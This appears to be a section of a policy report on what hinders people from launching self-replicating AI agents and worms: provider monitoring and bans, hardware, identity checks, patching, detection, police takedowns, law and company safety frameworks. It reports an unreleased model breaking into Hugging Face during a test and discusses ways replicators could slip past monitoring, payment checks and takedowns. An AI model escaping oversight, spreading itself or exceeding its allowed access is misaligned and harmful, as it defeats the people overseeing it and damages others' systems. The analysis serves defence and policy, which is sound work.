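A builder who has found a model that does not refuse still needs computers to run the agent on, money or stolen access to get them, and enough time before somebody shuts the copies down. Fine-tuning a model does not remove these obstacles. Before launch, some reduce the number of people who can start a replicator or would dare to, while others lower the reproduction number, *R*, after launch.

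| Obstacle | Before launch | After launch | Works against a builder who uses only downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider filters and account bans | Can deny a builder help with the harness | Can cut off copies that rent their model | Only if the builder also wants a closed model's help |
| Need for suitable hardware | Stops few people | Limits where a copy can run its own model | Yes |
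| Identity and payment checks | Stop few people, but leave a trail | Can stop copies that need new accounts | Only if the builder or the copies rent servers |
| Patching and network separation | Little effect | Leave a worm fewer machines to infect | Yes, against worms |
| Detection and removal | Little effect | Shorten each copy's life | Yes |
| Takedowns by police | Fear of arrest deters some | Can remove many copies at once | Yes, but less easily |
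| Criminal law | Deters some | No direct effect on copies | Yes |

### Filters and account bans

Filters can stop a builder even when the model would have helped, but thorough monitoring requires more computing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's newest system checks a model's internal activity for warning signs at every token. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, so a timely alert might come before the first copy was running.

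The system can only catch activity on models it covers. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and nobody was monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and since 7 August has applied it to all use of its Astra model that involves tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A builder would get far more help from such a model than from Qwen3.6-27B, so its filters matter more.

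Account bans often come late. The users of about two thirds of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking-related violations had already got help with malware. A banned builder can open another account or steal somebody's access key, as several of the hackers Anthropic investigated did.

Account bans probably do more good after launch than before it, if the copies rent their model from a provider. A provider that recognises one copy can search its records for others with similar instructions and close all their accounts together. That would set back a population of agents much more than a ban sets back a human builder, who can sign up again.

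### Hardware, identity and payment

Hardware stops few people from launching a replicator. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one processor, which can be rented cheaply, and Air and colleagues note that the model is also small enough to run on the best home graphics cards.

The copies face a harder problem, because they have to find suitable machines themselves. If a copy of a worm captures *m* machines before somebody removes it, and a share *h* of them can run its model, it makes *m* × *h* copies that can run their own model. In the Toronto laboratory, 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have suitable processors, so *h* was about 15%. If *h* were 1 in 500 on a real network, each copy would have to capture 500 machines to replace itself.

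The Toronto worm partly avoids this by letting copies on ordinary machines use a model on a captured processor elsewhere. But that gives defenders a short list of machines to check first. If a company has three servers that can run the model, cleaning those three would stop every other copy from planning its next attack, unless that copy could reach a processor outside the company.

This obstacle is likely to weaken. Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep getting smaller while more companies install processors that can run them. Forrester, a consultancy, adds in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that a worm could use the "AI PCs" now appearing in offices, which are built to run models locally.

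Some of Air and colleagues' agents also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the parent, though nobody had suggested it. A builder who did not want to depend on Hugging Face or a similar site could have each copy carry the weights.

AI agents have often failed identity checks, but a builder can pass them with their own passport. That puts the builder's name on the account, which might deter a criminal but not someone like Wen, who wants people to know who he is.

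If each copy must open its own account after launch and passes the checks with probability *a*, *R* falls to *aR*. If only one in five passed, for example, an *R* of 3 would become 0.6 and the population would die out. If the copies instead share the builder's account, they avoid further checks, but the host can shut them all down by closing it. Payment cards present the same tradeoff, since a hundred are hard to obtain and a single shared card is easy to cancel.

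Cryptocurrency and hosts that don't vet their customers, such as Conway Cloud, weaken both checks. An AI worm avoids the checks because it doesn't rent anything.

### Patching, separation and detection

Patching, or installing updates that fix known software flaws, has worked against ordinary worms because each one carries a fixed set of attacks. But Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had been available for months before either worm struck.

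An AI worm can try another route when a patch closes one, and no software update fixes a reused password. Forrester adds that patching alone is not a workable defence for companies that still depend on old systems. Patching still lowers *R* by removing targets, but it is unlikely to stop such a worm completely.

Dividing a network into parts that can't freely contact one another should help against any worm, however it breaks in. Clark multiplies the Toronto worm's success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and copying itself, and gets about 37% overall. In the laboratory, every machine could reach the other 32. If each copy could reach only two vulnerable machines, with one attempt at each, it would make 0.74 new copies on average at that success rate, and the worm would die out.

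The worm also kept returning to machines that had resisted it, so with enough time it might have captured both. Separation therefore works best if defenders also remove copies quickly and cancel any passwords the worm has stolen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists cancelling credentials and isolating infected machines among the measures that still work against it. In the run where the researchers missed one copy, it reinfected the network using passwords that nobody had changed.

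The better the model, the faster defenders must act. If a copy running Qwen3.5-122B made one attempt an hour and succeeded at the first-hop rate that Air and colleagues measured, counting refusals as failures, it would take about 14 hours to make one working copy. Defenders who removed every copy sooner than that would keep *R* below 1. If the model were as good as Claude Opus 4.6, they would have about 80 minutes. Both times are much shorter than the ten days a typical company takes to notice an intruder.

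An AI worm may be easier to notice than the average intruder. Forrester thinks a normal company would probably have detected the Toronto worm, because it moved slowly and did not hide. Nearly half of its attempts to exploit a weakness failed, and each failure could have triggered an alarm. Companies can also set up decoy machines that employees have no reason to contact, so any connection to one is suspicious.

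Air and colleagues list other signs of a replicating agent, including very large file transfers, unusual processor use and network scanning, but they doubt that these would be enough to detect one. Their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no single pattern to look for. Companies that work with AI also move models between servers every day.

Clark suggests that people may eventually release AI agents onto the internet to act as white blood cells against hostile ones. Guan and colleagues more modestly suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. Letting such a program spread freely has caused problems before. In 2003 a worm called Welchia removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the missing update, but generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

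### Taking down a population

Police usually defeat a botnet by seizing the servers that send it commands. When they did this to Emotet in January 2021, the infected machines began contacting the police instead of the criminals. In April the police used the same connection to send a program that removed the malware. Emotet returned in November with the help of another botnet, TrickBot.

The operation suppressed Emotet for about ten months, longer than the four to seven months that perfect refusals in closed models might delay a builder. It worked against criminals who were already active. It also required cooperation between eight countries and a command system that the police could take over.

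A replicator might have no such system. Police have sometimes succeeded against networks that had no central server. In 2014 the FBI and its partners fed false addresses to the machines in GameOver Zeus, which passed commands to one another, and disrupted the network. But those machines were still waiting for commands. If a replicator accepts none, the police have nothing to impersonate, and somebody has to clean each machine separately.

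The effect of a partial takedown would not last long. If a population doubles every three days and a takedown removes 99% of it, the survivors would need between six and seven doublings, or about 20 days, to restore the population to its original size. A takedown has a lasting effect only if it removes every copy or if defenders use the time to bring *R* below 1, for example by fixing the weaknesses that let the worm spread.

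### Which acts are already crimes

A builder who releases a worm commits a crime in most countries, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first internet worms, reportedly to measure the size of the network, and lost control of the worm. A jury convicted him under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received probation, community service and a fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to damage them. A hobbyist who released an AI worm out of curiosity would be in much the same legal position.

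Paying for copies with stolen cards or access keys is also a crime. In some countries, the builder may break the law even before launching the agent. British law, for example, makes it an offence to create or supply a hacking tool intending that somebody use it in an attack. Researchers who build a worm to study it in a closed laboratory do not have that intention.

A builder whose agent copies itself only onto servers it has honestly rented probably commits none of these crimes, because the host has agreed to let the customer use them. If the host's rules forbid self-replicating agents, the builder has broken a contract, which is usually a civil matter. In 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people do not break the federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. By similar reasoning, breaking a host's rules would seldom be a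 crime under that law.

A builder could still get into legal trouble over what the agent does next. If the copies ran scams to pay for their servers, prosecutors could consider fraud charges, but they would generally have to prove that the builder intended to defraud someone. That would be difficult if the builder, like Wen, had told the agents to do only honest work. The victims could instead sue for negligence if they could identify the builder. The law is therefore much clearer about a worm than about an agent that spreads by renting servers, even if nobody can shut down either.

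Recent AI laws don't close this gap, because they mainly regulate the companies that develop models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The risks it covers include losing control of a model, such as when a model acts on its own in a way that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. Someone who downloads a model to build a replicator does not take on the developer's duties.

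### American proposals on liability

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

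Whether this would cover a deliberately released replicator depends on whose intentions count. If a builder tells an agent to copy itself, the builder intends the copying but the model's developer does not. A law covering only actions nobody ordered would exclude this case, while one covering anything the developer didn't intend might let victims sue the developer, giving it a strong financial reason to improve refusals and filters. Either way, the builder would face no new penalty, because the liability falls on the developer. Victims might also struggle to collect damages from Chinese developers, such as the makers of Qwen and GLM.

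The other two proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. That could keep some future American models from builders, but it would not affect weights they have already downloaded.

### Replication in company safety frameworks

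Some AI companies publish policies that list the abilities that would lead them to tighten their safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped replication from its thresholds for stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. The companies' documents support both claims.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated the ability to replicate as a reason for stricter safeguards, but the company changed this in October 2024. According to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, then decided that replication at the level it first considered did not require the stricter safeguards.

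Replication became part of a "checkpoint", a sign that a model needed further testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the checkpoint at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and mentioned replication only in brackets, as another ability that might deserve attention. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has no checkpoint for replication. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with bad goals, and automated research.

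*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the 2024 change, criticizes the new policy for not addressing, apart from the bracketed remark, models that copy themselves out of the company or scheme against it. The old policy aimed both to contain the model and to prevent its theft, while the new one covered only security. This is a good objection if the worry is a model that escapes, but it matters less for human builders, who can download a model that nobody is trying to contain.

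The definition of the threat in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes agents that people instruct to replicate. It describes a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". OpenAI made this a research category because it thought its account of the threat was not yet mature enough for the closer scrutiny it gives to biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

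But the definition excludes any replicator that relies on abilities OpenAI already tracks. An AI worm would therefore come under cybersecurity, where a dangerous result can delay a release. An agent that earns money and rents servers would stay in the research category, so a dangerous result couldn't delay a release. Hacking laws probably don't cover this kind of agent either.

OpenAI also set a very high threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, falls far short of it. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and NotPetya's damage was about ten times that dollar figure. The framework's most serious level of lost control includes a model that can gather resources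 while people actively try to stop it. However, OpenAI describes most of these levels as exploratory, and OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach when it published the new one in May.

Critics disagreed about OpenAI's change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi argued that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is "doomed", particularly with autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, was milder and said the research categories seemed good. A year after OpenAI called the threat immature, Air and colleagues had measured replication from the break-in to the working copy. Their work helps thezvi's case because it makes it harder for companies to argue that they can't test for replication, though they can still argue that it would not cause enough harm to qualify.

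OpenAI may still change its mind. Constantin reports that in August 2026 the company began rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the models OpenAI was building.

Even a strict threshold at both companies would have a limited effect on builders, since it would not bind other developers. Anthropic similarly argues about safety in general that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policies tied each level of ability to the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

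### Whether to limit open-weight releases

The case for limiting open-weight releases is that a builder who has the weights can get around most of the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back once they are released. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that a model might be unable to pass the policy's tests against misuse if somebody released the weights, because the safeguards would be easy to remove.

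Permissive releases can also weaken the protections on closed models. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk and announce it publicly, and its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's.

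Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers who built the Toronto worm, thinks restricting open models is the wrong answer. He told Wired that researchers need wider access to advanced AI to understand and reduce the dangers. Anything widely available can do harm, he said, but access to open-weight models is "absolutely critical for building our defenses".

Much of the research on replication supports him. Hossain and colleagues needed the model weights to test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, and Air and colleagues needed them to show that a copy could run by itself. A defender who uses a closed model also relies on its filters to distinguish defence from attack. When Hintze used Claude Opus 5.5, a filter blocked it from writing a harmless replicator, which suggests that filters sometimes fail to make this distinction.

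Papernot's team nevertheless withheld its worm's code and plans to share it only with vetted researchers. This fits his view, since a finished worm has few uses besides attack, while a general model has thousands. As a compromise, a model developer could similarly give the weights to vetted defenders first and publish them some months later, after defenders had fixed the worst weaknesses the model could find. Defenders outside the chosen group would have to wait, and one careless or dishonest recipient could leak the weights.

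Limits would come too late to stop simple replicators, but they could still delay the release of open-weight models that can break into well-defended networks. The delay would be valuable if defenders used the time well and nearly every developer able to build such a model took part. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%.
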